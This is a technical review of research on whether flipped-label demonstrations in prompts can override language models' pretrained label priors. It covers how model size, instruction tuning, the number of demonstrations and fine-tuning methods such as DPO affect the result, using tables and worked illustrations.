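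Instruction tuning made override harder in PaLM, but it evidently doesn't always prevent it. In these results, text-davinci-002 overrode its prior while an untuned model did not, and the paper lists text-davinci-002 among the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues declined to treat the tuned and untuned families as a matched comparison because they could not tell whether the base models were the same. Wei and Zhou attribute what appears to be the same fall to code-davinci-002, a model from a different family. However, the paper's appendix describes the pattern as especially clear in the InstructGPT family, so the paper's case doesn't depend on that one figure.

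Wei and colleagues described overriding a prior as an ability that emerges only in large models, but newer results put the threshold much lower. In Wang and colleagues' flipped-label tests, all the models, including two with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned the reversed mapping on tasks such as hate-speech classification. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the log odds of the flipped label against the usual one rose gradually across four Qwen3 base models, from −0.03 at 0.6 billion parameters to +0.14 at 1.7 billion, +0.35 at 4 billion and +1.05 at 8 billion. The largest model gave the flipped label nearly three times the probability of the usual one.

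The same paper splits these log odds into a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows the meaning of the label words. The word part was 1.03 times as large as the demonstration part in the smallest model and 0.73 times as large in the largest. If the flipped-label figure is the difference between the two parts, both were roughly 1 in the smallest model, while in the largest the word part was about 2.8 and the demonstration part about 3.9. The prior would then have grown with model size too, but more slowly than the effect of the demonstrations. This matters when comparing tuned models, because a model can have a stronger prior and still override it more easily.

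Model size had a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that 16 demonstrations raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15.1 points on items where the picture contradicted what the model had learned to expect, but lowered it by 1.6 points on ordinary items. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less specific to the contradictory items.

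### The 2024 replication with Llama

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the flipped-label test on the original and instruction-tuned chat versions of Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, half as many as Wei and colleagues used for two-class tasks. They used five datasets, with 1,000 test prompts and five random seeds for each, so the sampling error was much smaller.

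In both versions, larger models were more accurate with correct labels and lost more accuracy as more of the labels were flipped. Small chat models seldom did worse than guessing. Shi and colleagues describe the effect in the original models as "similar or even stronger", and consider this consistent with earlier suggestions that instruction tuning impairs in-context learning.

The chat models may therefore have resisted flipped labels slightly more, but the evidence is weak. The description is mainly about how the effect grows with size, and Shi and colleagues plot the two versions separately without testing the difference. The paper also reports that the large chat models overrode their priors, which no Flan-PaLM model did. The replication supports the effect of size much more clearly than the effect of instruction tuning. It also has no arbitrary-label test, so even a clear difference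 between the versions could have come from weaker learning from the demonstrations.

Shi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the effect of size. In their simplest case, a one-layer model learns a linear relationship from M noisy demonstrations, and its size is the number of features it can use. Suppose a small model with r features already covers everything relevant. A larger model with r′ features then has extra error of about

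(r′ − r)(S + σ²) / M

where S is the strength of the signal and σ² is the amount of label noise. The larger model does worse because it also picks up irrelevant features.

That plausibly explains sensitivity to random errors, but the labels in a fully flipped prompt follow a consistent rule. The extra error in the formula shrinks as M grows, whereas more flipped demonstrations should make override more likely. The theory also doesn't address instruction tuning. Shi and colleagues treat override as a lack of robustness, so they would consider a model that learns the demonstrated rule well to be fragile.

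### Tests on newer pairs of models

Few studies directly test newer pairs of base and tuned models with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar tested one such pair, Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, with up to eight demonstrations. The table gives accuracy on the usual labels for the five two-class tasks with eight demonstrations. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and IMDB is a second set of film reviews.

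| Task | Base, correct labels | Base, flipped labels | Tuned, correct labels | Tuned, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.9% | 37.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| IMDB | 92.2% | 41.1% | 93.7% | 48.4% |
| ETHOS | 75.2% | 34.6% | 66.8% | 53.7% |
| QQP | 77.3% | 60.1% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| MRPC | 71.1% | 54.4% | 64.6% | 44.7% |

Replacing correct labels with flipped ones lowers scores by an average of 36 points in the base model and 26 in the tuned one. The drop is smaller in the tuned model on every task except MRPC. The drops differ most on hate speech, where the base model gives the flipped label about 65% of the time and the tuned model stays near chance. These results are in the same direction as the PaLM comparison, though the tuned model also scores slightly below 50% on the two film-review sets.

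The tuned model's low accuracy on MRPC is more likely to come from a general bias towards one of the two answers than from the model overriding its prior more easily. With a single demonstration, it scored 46.5% when the label was correct and 47.2% when it was flipped, so flipping had little to do with the low accuracy.

Three other tasks had three or four classes, so Krishna Kumar replaced each label with that of the next class instead of swapping two. The tuned model lost less accuracy than the base model on news topics (42 points against 50), but about 5 points more on each of two entailment datasets. Wrong labels affected the tuned model less than the base model on five of the eight tasks. This result is suggestive, but it comes from a single pair of small models and one prompt design.

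Each prompt opened with an instruction, such as to classify a review as "POS" or "NEG", so flipped demonstrations contradicted an explicit instruction as well as the prior. A model trained to follow instructions might stick to the usual labels for that reason, without having a stronger prior about them. Wei and colleagues used default prompts that had no such instruction and marked the examples only with "Input" and "Output". They found that a layout naming the task ("Review" and "Sentiment", for instance) made the smallest Codex model they tested worse at learning arbitrary labels, so a few words of context can affect how much a model uses the demonstrations.

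The table also counts against Krishna Kumar's claim that small models cannot adopt flipped labels, because the base model gave the flipped label in 59 to 65% of its answers on three tasks. However, neither version followed the flipped labels reliably. Other recent tests also found substantial failures. For example, in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did badly on a navigation puzzle with "yes" and "no" reversed.

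Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three more recent models, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used a broader set of tasks where the model has to adjust its expectations to the examples in the prompt, such as predicting one person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models received whichever of three prompt formats suited them best, so an unfamiliar format is unlikely to explain the losses.

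This contrast resembles the one between PaLM and Flan-PaLM, because tuning did little harm when demonstrations drew on existing knowledge and more when they had to change the model's prior. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the prior from other causes. Sorensen and colleagues suggest very strong priors as one possible explanation, along with too much training on tasks with a single right answer and overfitting to particular benchmarks. Many of the losses were small. On a set of survey answers from individuals, for example, the three tuned models scored between 0.5 and 2.2 points below their base versions.

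Evidence about facts points in the same direction. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared base and tuned models on statements that both versions believed, about city locations, medical uses and word definitions. The tuned model's beliefs were more stable in 77.8% of the comparisons, although the size and direction of the effect varied. The definitions are closest to a label test, since flipped labels also require a model to go against the meaning of a word. But how firmly a model holds a definition may not predict how firmly it keeps to its usual labels for reviews.

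The model pairs in the experiments by Krishna Kumar and by Sorensen and colleagues all have between 8 and 14 billion parameters. The results give some support to the idea that tuned models are harder to influence with demonstrations, but the experiments don't repeat the PaLM test at a scale close to 540 billion parameters.

### What a fixed number of demonstrations cannot show

Flan-PaLM's failure to go below chance shows only that, on average, up to 32 demonstrations did not override its prior. It doesn't show how many more would be needed, or whether any number would be enough. Models scoring 51% and 90% would both count as failures, but the model at 51% might need only one more demonstration to fall below chance.

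The following illustration uses Bigelow and colleagues' formula with α = 0.5. The base model starts with log odds of −4.6 and γ = 1. Each other row changes one thing, by an amount chosen so that the tuned model gives the flipped label 26% of the time after 32 demonstrations. The last row multiplies the formula's result by a ceiling of 0.35.

| Model | 32 demonstrations | 64 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
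|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 74% | 97% | 100% |
| Tuned, with a stronger prior (−6.7) | 26% | 79% | 99% |
| Tuned, with weaker evidence (γ = 0.63) | 26% | 61% | 93% |
| Tuned, with a lower ceiling | 26% | 34% | 35% |

With up to 32 demonstrations, the three tuned models would look identical. By 128, the first two would nearly always follow the flipped labels, while the third would still mostly ignore them. The first two would still be hard to tell apart, especially with 100 test items per dataset.

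Comparing results between studies is even harder because they used different numbers of demonstrations. Wei and colleagues used 32 for two-class tasks, Shi and colleagues used 16, and Krishna Kumar used at most 8. In this illustration, the base model would give the flipped label only 15% of the time after 8 demonstrations and 35% after 16. The same model could therefore seem to resist flipped labels in the two studies with fewer demonstrations and follow them in Wei and colleagues' study.

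## What happens to flipped-label predictions as demonstrations increase

A test with 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations measures a model's predictions at only that number. Kossen and colleagues varied the number from zero to as many as fitted into each model's context window, the longest text it can process at once. They found that models learn flipped labels well enough to beat guessing but stay less certain about them than about the usual labels. They concluded that in-context learning can't fully overcome the preferences a model acquires in pretraining. The finding is well supported, but the conclusion depends on what counts as overcoming a preference.

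### One pass through the prompt, a prediction at every count

As a language model processes a prompt, it computes probabilities for the next token at every position. Researchers normally use only the last set, which is the prediction for the test item. Kossen and colleagues collected the probabilities computed just before each demonstration's label. Those before the first label are a prediction with no demonstrations, and those before the 41st are a prediction after 40. A single pass through the prompt therefore gives a prediction for every number of demonstrations, with no extra computation.

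The probabilities cover only the task's own labels and are rescaled to add up to 1. This makes the curves easy to compare but hides any probability the model gives to other words. The prompt always contains the demonstrated labels rather than the model's own guesses, so an early mistake can't affect later predictions.

They ran ten models: LLaMa with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters, LLaMa-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion, and Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. The nine tasks were film-review sentiment (SST-2), subjective versus objective sentences (Subj), financial sentiment, hate speech, news topics (AG News), pairs of medical questions, paraphrases (MRPC) and two tests of whether one sentence follows from another (RTE and WNLI). Financial sentiment has three classes and AG News has four, so instead of swapping two labels, they gave each class the label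 of the next one, for example labeling a sports story "business".

The number of demonstrations that fit in a prompt depended on the model and the length of the texts. LLaMa and Falcon accept 2,048 tokens, and LLaMa-2 accepts 4,096. A prompt could therefore hold 140 film-review sentences or 28 RTE items for LLaMa-2, and 67 or 15 for Falcon. For flipped labels, the accuracies are averages over 100 random selections of demonstrations, and most have a margin of error of several points.

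### Changing the answer and matching the certainty

Demonstrations override the prior if the model gives flipped labels more often than the usual ones. For its probabilities to converge, the model must also become as certain of the flipped labels as it would have been of the usual ones. This requirement is much stricter and can't be tested by measuring accuracy.

Kossen and colleagues therefore also measured log likelihood and entropy. Log likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, which is the flipped label in the flipped setting. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels. With two labels, it ranges from 0, when the model is certain, to 0.69, when the model gives both labels equal probability.

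| Probability of the flipped label | Model's answer | Entropy | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | usual label | 0.10 | −3.91 |
| 0.30 | usual label | 0.61 | −1.20 |
| 0.50 | tie | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | flipped label | 0.61 | −0.36 |
| 0.98 | flipped label | 0.10 | −0.02 |

A model that gave the flipped label a probability of 0.70 every time would score 100% accuracy, the same as one that gave it 0.98. Entropy distinguishes these two models, but it is the same whether the flipped label gets 0.02 or 0.98. Low entropy could therefore mean that the model has learned the flip or that it still confidently predicts the original label, so entropy is only informative alongside accuracy or log likelihood.

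The next table gives the gaps between the two settings at the largest number of demonstrations, calculated as the result with the usual labels minus the result with flipped labels. With flipped labels, the model was less accurate if the accuracy gap is positive and less certain if the entropy gap is negative.

| Task | LLaMa-2-70B: accuracy, entropy | Falcon-40B: accuracy, entropy | Falcon-40B, tuned: accuracy, entropy |
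|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 points, −0.17 | 15 points, −0.39 | 29 points, −0.48 |
| Subj | 1 point, −0.10 | 17 points, −0.23 | 30 points, −0.16 |
| Hate speech | 0 points, −0.26 | 20 points, −0.19 | 53 points, −0.31 |
| Financial sentiment | 13 points, −0.40 | 36 points, −0.42 | 45 points, −0.43 |
| AG News | 51 points, −1.00 | 58 points, −0.90 | 49 points, −0.92 |

On the first three tasks, LLaMa-2-70B was about as accurate with flipped labels as with the usual ones, and none of the three differences is distinguishable from zero. Judged by its answers, the model had overridden its prior almost completely. But its entropy was still clearly higher with flipped labels on all three tasks, so its probabilities had not converged to those it gave with the usual labels.

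On AG News, by contrast, the 51-point gap means that LLaMa-2-70B scored at most 49% with the rotated labels after 45 demonstrations, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. That could still be above the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, but it is far from a complete override. Rotating several labels may be harder than swapping two. Kossen and colleagues make this point about financial sentiment, where rotating the labels changes "neutral" but reversing their order would not.

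### Is the gap caused by the prior?

Several of their other results suggest that the log odds start above zero for the usual labels, near zero for arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B", and below zero for flipped labels. The usual labels were the quickest to learn, followed by arbitrary labels and then flipped ones. It made little difference which class was "A" and which was "B".

Kossen and colleagues provide a control with a task outside the pretraining data, in which models identified which co-author had written a private message. The models can't have had much of a prior about whose style was whose. When the names were swapped, the LLaMa-2 models reached very similar accuracy to that with the right names or arbitrary letters, with only small differences in certainty. Swapping labels therefore makes little difference when the model has no prior favoring the original assignment.

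They also tried calibration, which divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label by default. The gaps remained, so a general bias toward one of the words doesn't explain them.

Another experiment placed the test sentence, with its flipped label, among ten SST-2 demonstrations. Accuracy rose with one copy of the sentence and reached 100% with four. The models could evidently copy a flipped label reliably from a repeated example, but they were less reliable at applying the flipped rule to a sentence they had not seen.

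### Does a lasting gap mean a ceiling?

Kossen and colleagues argue that more demonstrations are unlikely to close the gap, because the curves for flipped labels level off. The levelling off matters more here than the gap, since a learner that will eventually converge can still have a large gap after many demonstrations.

Suppose a model starts with log odds of 2 in favour of the usual reading, a probability of 0.88, and N demonstrations add 0.5√N in favour of whichever reading they support. This is a case of the formula that Bigelow and colleagues use. For any N, the log odds of the demonstrated reading are 4 higher with usual labels than with flipped labels. The two probabilities slowly converge because both approach 1.

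| Demonstrations | Usual labels: probability of correct label | Flipped labels: probability of correct label | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.982 | 0.500 | −0.60 |
| 64 | 0.998 | 0.881 | −0.35 |
| 140 | 1.000 | 0.980 | −0.09 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.998 | −0.02 |

If its context window ended at 64 demonstrations, this learner would show an entropy gap of 0.35, close to Falcon-40B's 0.39 on SST-2, even though nothing in the illustration prevents it from learning the flip. (The numbers are illustrative and not fitted to Falcon.) But its curve would still be climbing at 64, whereas the measured curves had flattened, so the evidence for a ceiling is the flattening rather than the size of the gap.

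It is hard to judge how far that evidence extends, because the models' context windows limited the number of demonstrations. One rough check is to compare LLaMa with LLaMa-2, whose window is twice as long. On SST-2, the largest LLaMa had an accuracy gap of 15 points and an entropy gap of 0.35 after 66 demonstrations. The largest LLaMa-2 had gaps of 2 points and 0.17 after 140. More demonstrations could explain the improvement, but so could a better model. For the 7-billion-parameter versions, the accuracy gap grew from 22 points with LLaMa to 34 with LLaMa-2, so doubling the number of demonstrations doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

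### The instruction-tuned Falcon models

Each Falcon model received as many demonstrations as its context window could hold, so the two Falcon pairs allow a comparison that the studies with fixed demonstration counts could not make. For the 40-billion-parameter pair, tuning had a mixed effect on the entropy gap, widening it on SST-2 (from −0.39 to −0.48) and hate speech (from −0.19 to −0.31) but narrowing it on Subj (from −0.23 to −0.16).

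The accuracy gap between the usual and flipped labels changed more consistently. Tuning roughly doubled it on SST-2 and Subj and raised it from 20 to 53 points on hate speech. The gap also grew on financial sentiment and shrank on AG News, but both changes are within the margin of error. On Subj, the log-likelihood gap also rose, from 0.25 to 0.37, even though the entropy gap shrank. The tuned model probably gave some of its wrong answers there with more confidence, rather than getting better at predicting flipped labels.

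The smaller Falcon shows this problem with the entropy gap even more clearly. On AG News, tuning widened the accuracy gap from 63 to 71 points and the log-likelihood gap from 1.38 to 2.29. It also cut the entropy gap from 0.52 to 0.22, which on its own would look like progress towards the rotated labels.

Gaps can also widen because a tuned model does better with the usual labels, so they don't measure resistance directly. But accuracy with the usual labels can't exceed 100%, so the gap limits how often a model can have given the flipped label. On SST-2, the tuned Falcon-7B had an accuracy gap of 63 points, so it gave the flipped label at most about 37% of the time, with a standard error of about 6 points. The limit for its base version was 51%. The tuned model still favoured the usual labels after 67 flipped-label demonstrations, about twice as many as Wei and colleagues had given Flan-PaLM.

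This is fairly direct evidence that filling the context window with demonstrations does not always make a small instruction-tuned model follow flipped labels. However, it comes from one 2023 model with a context window that is short by current standards. Kossen and colleagues also note that they tested no models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference tuning.

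### Explaining the flip in words

The researchers then told the models about the flip before showing them the demonstrations. In one version of the instruction, they wrote that negative meant positive and positive meant negative. In another, they told the model to ignore all prior knowledge, and in a third, they told it to flip the meaning of every answer.

The first and third versions of the instructions helped LLaMa-65B and Falcon-40B on SST-2 only when there were few demonstrations. Performance sometimes dipped after the initial gain, and with many demonstrations none of the versions helped. The curves levelled off short of the result with the usual labels, as they had without instructions. SST-2 was the most favourable case. The instructions had surprisingly little effect on LLaMa-2-70B.

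If an explanation only changed the starting odds, its benefit should persist in the log odds however many demonstrations followed. Since the benefit disappeared, the starting odds are probably not the only thing that held the models back. Their performance may have had a ceiling that better starting odds couldn't raise. Or the instruction may have had less effect as more text came between it and the test item, as Kossen and colleagues tentatively suggest to explain the dip. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because the instruction always came first. Repeating it just before the test item would have helped separate them.

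They suspected that more capable models might correctly flip all their answers from an instruction alone, but were unsure whether the instruction would also let models learn as well from flipped demonstrations as from ordinary ones.

### Recent demonstrations count for more

The order of the demonstrations also affects predictions. Kossen and colleagues built prompts in which half the demonstrations had the usual labels and half had flipped ones, arranged in three ways: usual labels first, flipped labels first, or strictly alternating. The model's predictions at the end of the prompt differed significantly between the three arrangements in almost every combination of task and model, which suggests that the demonstrations did not all carry the same weight. Predictions leaned towards whichever kind of label came last, and began to shift right after the labels changed.

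One apparent exception, LLaMa-2-70B on hate speech, depended on block length. Its predictions clearly differed when the labels changed after 30 demonstrations.

Recency can limit how much evidence accumulates, even in a prompt where every label is flipped and no recent demonstration supports the original labels. Suppose that each demonstration counts 90% as much as the one after it. Ten demonstrations then count as much as 6.5 at full weight, thirty count as much as 9.6, and no number counts as much as more than 10. A model that needed the equivalent of 12 would never reach its crossing point. Its curve would flatten because older evidence fades, but this would look like a permanent effect of pretraining. If the weights fall off more slowly, as in a power law with an exponent below 1, the total grows without limit and the crossing point is only delayed.

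The experiments don't show which kind of decline applies. They also used prompts in which the labelling rule changed, and a model might weigh demonstrations more evenly when they all agree.

### The disagreement with Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues claimed that large models can override prior knowledge and that small models do not change their predictions when given flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues write that their own results support neither claim.

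The two groups disagree less about large models than this suggests. The earlier claim was only that these models give the flipped label more often than the original one, which LLaMa-2-70B easily did on SST-2, Subj and hate speech. The objection is about how certain the model is, which Wei and colleagues did not measure. Both findings can be true, because a model can give the flipped label nearly every time and still be less sure of it. It is also fair to say that "override" suggests a complete replacement of the prior, but this concerns only the wording.

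The criticism of the claim about small models is stronger. LLaMa-2-7B was 3 points more accurate on Subj with flipped labels than with the usual ones, a difference well within the margin of error, so it seems to have learned both equally well. Wei and colleagues report a similar result in their appendix. On their version of Subj, flipping the labels lowered accuracy for every model, including the small ones, and they write that they don't know why this task is different. One plausible reason is that the prior is weaker, because "subjective" and "objective" suggest a less definite way of sorting sentences than "positive" and "negative" do.

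Small models still had much more trouble than large ones on tasks with a strong prior. The accuracy gap on SST-2 was 34 points for LLaMa-2-7B, 14 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 2 for the largest. It would be more accurate than the earlier claim to say that small models respond to flipped labels, but on some tasks not enough to override their prior within the available context window.

The number of demonstrations may also account for part of the disagreement. LLaMa-2 was tested with up to 79 demonstrations on Subj and 140 on SST-2, compared with 32 in the main tests of Wei and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also found that models did better on flipped labels when given more demonstrations. State-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, learned flipped labels along a similar curve to ordinary transformers, but the transformers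 gained the most from additional demonstrations.

### Eight demonstrations or 128

The strongest claim that small models can't learn flipped labels comes from Krishna Kumar's November 2025 experiments. He tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using 1, 2, 4 or 8 demonstrations, and reported a semantic override rate of zero. The rate is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both. This is also true of his tasks with three or four classes, because he flipped their labels by rotating them, which changes every label.

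The paper's introduction describes the rate differently, as the share of answers that are correct under the flipped mapping. The paper reports that share as "prompt alignment". For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight demonstrations, it ranged from 21% on AG News to 55% on MRPC.

The effect of the flipped labels was also still growing at eight demonstrations, the most the experiment tested. On the sentiment tasks, the model's accuracy on the usual labels fell by 5 to 10 points with one flipped demonstration and by more than 40 with eight. The experiment therefore leaves open whether 16 or 100 demonstrations would have produced a clear override. Its conclusion that prompting can't change what labels mean at these model sizes goes well beyond what eight demonstrations can establish.

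Bigelow and colleagues tested many more demonstrations, with the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as their main model. In one experiment, the model labelled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative after up to 128 demonstrations with permuted labels. They sampled 100 sequences of demonstrations at each count. The model eventually gave the flipped labels, but it needed substantially more demonstrations than it did to adopt a persona in their other experiments.

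They don't give the number of demonstrations at which the model crossed over to the flipped label. Their formula predicted the probability of the flipped label well, with a correlation of 0.96 on data left out of the fitting. That figure covers prompts with and without activation steering, so it only partly tests how well the formula predicts the effect of demonstrations. They also compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each to save computing power, which might have affected how well it learned.

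With three labels, the formula places the crossing point at 50%, where the flipped label is as probable as the other two together. But the flipped label can already be the most probable answer at 40%, if the other two have 30% each, so the model's answer first changes before the crossing point.

This experiment is strong evidence that a small tuned model can follow flipped labels at least partly. Determining whether the model becomes as certain as it would with the usual labels would require the same curve for correctly labelled demonstrations.

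Bigelow and colleagues took the task from a 2024 study of many-shot prompting by Agarwal and colleagues. Other papers cite that study for different conclusions. Liu cites it as showing that many demonstrations can overcome biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that label meanings are hard to override in smaller models, even with hundreds of demonstrations. Both could be true if the result depends on model size.

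### Learning the same labels by fine-tuning

*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares putting examples with arbitrary labels in a model's prompt with fine-tuning the model on them. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A straight line divided the 10,000 possible pairs into two classes, labelled "Baz" and "Rud", and the researchers varied the line's angle. They gave Llama3-8B up to 200 examples per class, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, and kept the order the same for both.

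Prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy at similar speed, but the fine-tuned model was consistently more confident. The prompted model tended to extend a label along rows and columns containing numbers it had already seen, and to divide the classes by which number was larger, which corresponds to a line at 45 degrees. Its answers implied a line steeper than the true one at 30 degrees and shallower at 60. These biases remained with 200 examples per class, when accuracy had stopped improving. The fine-tuned model also did best at the convenient angles, but its bias towards 45 degrees was weaker.

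This experiment doesn't test override, because the labels had no meaning for the model to overcome. It does show that a prior about the rule itself persisted after 400 demonstrations, even though accuracy seemed to have leveled off. The remaining bias isn't necessarily a failure to learn. Even 400 examples leave some doubt about exactly where the boundary lies, and any learner with a prior would use it to classify points near the boundary.

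The model failed more seriously when the two labels in the examples strictly alternated. It gave every test item the next label in the sequence, regardless of the numbers. This happened with all ten sets of examples, but longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. A researcher who balanced a flipped-label prompt by alternating "positive" and "negative" might get the same result and mistake it for resistance to the flip.

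Confavreux and colleagues repeated the main tests on newer models, including Qwen3-8B and two sizes of Gemma 3, and found the same kinds of bias. Several of the newer or larger models learned the task less well than Llama3-8B.

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when labels contradict their usual meaning. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* reports that, on the navigation puzzle with "yes" and "no" reversed, fine-tuned models did significantly better than models given only demonstrations. This suggests that models can learn the flipped task but have difficulty learning it from the prompt. However, this is one task, and the comparison doesn't show how prompting would have done with many more examples.

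### When the context window looks like a ceiling

Adding demonstrations makes the prompt longer. If a model uses information less well as its context window fills up, this can cancel out the benefit of the extra evidence. Accuracy then stops rising, as if it had reached a ceiling.

For example, suppose a model starts with log odds of −7 for the flipped label, and N demonstrations add √N. After 64 demonstrations, the flipped label has a probability of 73%. After 128, the probability should be 99%. But if the model can use only 70% of the evidence in the longer prompt, the probability stays at about 72%. Someone looking at these two results would infer a ceiling just above 70%, but a model with a longer context window might have no such limit.

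Kossen and colleagues stopped at each model's advertised limit because performance deteriorates beyond it, but performance could also decline gradually before the limit. In their results for the Falcon models on SST-2, the log likelihood of the usual labels kept improving at larger demonstration counts, which is some evidence that the models were not generally losing the ability to use their prompts. The usual labels are an imperfect control, though, because a model can answer correctly from its prior even if it ignores the earlier demonstrations.

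Arbitrary labels are a better control, since a model can't get them right without using the prompt. If the curves for arbitrary and flipped labels both flatten at the same number of demonstrations, the likely cause is the length of the prompt. If only the flipped curve flattens, the cause is more likely to be the conflict with the prior. Liu's experiments show why such a control is needed. With 16 demonstrations that all had the same label, the small model Pythia-1B still got every item of the other class wrong, but its accuracy with balanced labels had also dropped at 16. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether more demonstrations would have helped a model that could handle them.

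Researchers could also separate the two by keeping the number of demonstrations fixed and lengthening the prompt with irrelevant text. Any fall in accuracy would then measure the effect of length alone. Another option is to give the same 140 flipped reviews to a model with a context window large enough that the reviews fill only a small part of it. Among the experiments described here that state their counts, 140 is the largest number of flipped demonstrations in one prompt, and the models tested with that many date from 2023. Current models accept far longer prompts, so the plateau in those curves may not apply to them.

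## Whether fine-tuning changes the prior or the knowledge of the task

A curve can also level off because fine-tuning has damaged the model's knowledge of the demonstrated task. In the two-task law from Arora and colleagues, this damage lowers the ceiling, P₊, which more demonstrations cannot raise. A changed prior only increases the number of demonstrations needed.

Real models are probably more flexible than the law, which treats the set of tasks as fixed. Large models can learn a simple new mapping from a prompt, as the tests with "foo" and "bar" showed, so a model that had lost such a mapping could perhaps relearn it from the demonstrations. Relearning is much less likely for knowledge that a prompt can't easily convey, such as a language or a large body of facts.

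Knowing what a model's prior and task knowledge were before fine-tuning helps show which of them changed. Nobody knows this for a model trained on web text, so Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text whose sources they controlled.

### Five artificial sources of text

Five hidden Markov models generated the text. A hidden Markov model has states that an observer can't see. At each step it moves at random to another state, with fixed probabilities, and then emits a visible symbol, with probabilities that depend on the state. For example, if a diary records only whether someone carried an umbrella each day, the weather is the hidden state and the diary entries are the visible symbols. Two models can use the same symbols in different patterns, so a short run of symbols is a clue to which model produced it.

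Each of the five sources serves as a task. Arora and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50 symbols and drew the training text from the five sources in equal proportions. They trained language models with the GPT-2 design, with 1 to 16 layers and 8 to 114 million weights. Each model used about the same amount of compute, so the smallest trained for 80 passes through the data and the largest for 5. Only models with at least three layers learned from demonstrations.

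A demonstration in this setting is a short run of symbols, and every run in a prompt comes from the same source. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct last symbol of each run and fitted their law to the resulting curve. Before fine-tuning, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, which matches the known mix of sources. This is reassuring because the law could have fitted the curve with priors that did not reflect that mix.

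### Light and heavy supervised fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on text from only one source, using from 1% to 100% of the amount of text a model sees in five passes through the pretraining data. The longest fine-tuning was as long as pretraining for the 16-layer model and about a fifth as long for the 3-layer model, which had made 27 passes in pretraining.

After a certain amount of fine-tuning, the fitted prior jumped to the favoured source. Larger models needed more fine-tuning text to reach that point. They had also made fewer passes through the pretraining data, so greater exposure to that data does not explain the difference. In a second set of runs, all the models made the same number of passes, which left the small ones undertrained. Arora and colleagues warn that those runs overstate the effects of size.

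With more fine-tuning, the model also gave lower probabilities to the other four sources' own text. In the law's terms, P₊ fell for those sources, so the model would continue their text less well even after identifying the source correctly. Arora and colleagues conclude that smaller amounts of fine-tuning strongly change the prior but not the model's knowledge of each task.

The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate how this difference affects the probability of the demonstrated answer. Before tuning, the demonstrated source has a prior of 0.2, with P₊ = 0.8 and P₋ = 0.2. Both kinds of fine-tuning cut the prior to 0.001, and heavy fine-tuning also halves P₊ to 0.4.

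| Demonstrations | Before fine-tuning | After light fine-tuning | After heavy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% | 21% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40% |

After light fine-tuning, ten demonstrations restore the old behaviour completely. After heavy fine-tuning, the crossing point doubles from 5 to 10 demonstrations, although the prior is the same, because each demonstration is weaker evidence. The curve then levels off at half its former height. Adding more demonstrations may therefore work well for a lightly tuned model but poorly for a heavily tuned one. Only the height at which the curve levels off distinguishes the two cases. Lee and colleagues likewise calculate errors for unlimited demonstrations in their theoretical study.

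The line between light and heavy fine-tuning is harder to place for a large model. Arora and colleagues write that the knowledge of the sources changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size, while the prior changed much more slowly in larger models. If that pattern continued, the range of fine-tuning that moves only the prior would shrink as models grew. But the caption of the accompanying plot describes the suppression of the other sources as slower in larger models, which doesn't quite agree with the text. The largest of these models is also about 70 times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter model, so neither description can be safely extrapolated to that size.

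### Preference tuning also damaged the favoured source

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment with DPO. In each training pair, the preferred text came from the favoured source and the rejected text from one of the other four. They used a tenth as much data as before, ranging from 0.1% to 10% of five passes.

DPO lowered the fitted probabilities for every source's own text, including the favoured source's. This is a known weakness of the method, which rewards the difference between the preferred and the rejected text regardless of how probable either is. Suppose that both start with a probability of 0.8. If only the rejected text falls, to 0.2, the preferred text becomes 4 times as probable as the rejected one. The ratio is the same if the preferred text falls to 0.4 and the rejected text to 0.1. DPO's objective scores the two outcomes equally, although in the second the model has become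 worse at both kinds of text.

The curves also changed shape as DPO continued, so the Bayesian law and its competitors all fitted worse. The poor fit makes the fitted numbers harder to interpret, and it could partly explain the apparent loss of knowledge. Still, the experiment gives no reason to assume that DPO only moves the prior. Arora and colleagues concluded that DPO affected more of the models' knowledge than supervised fine-tuning did.

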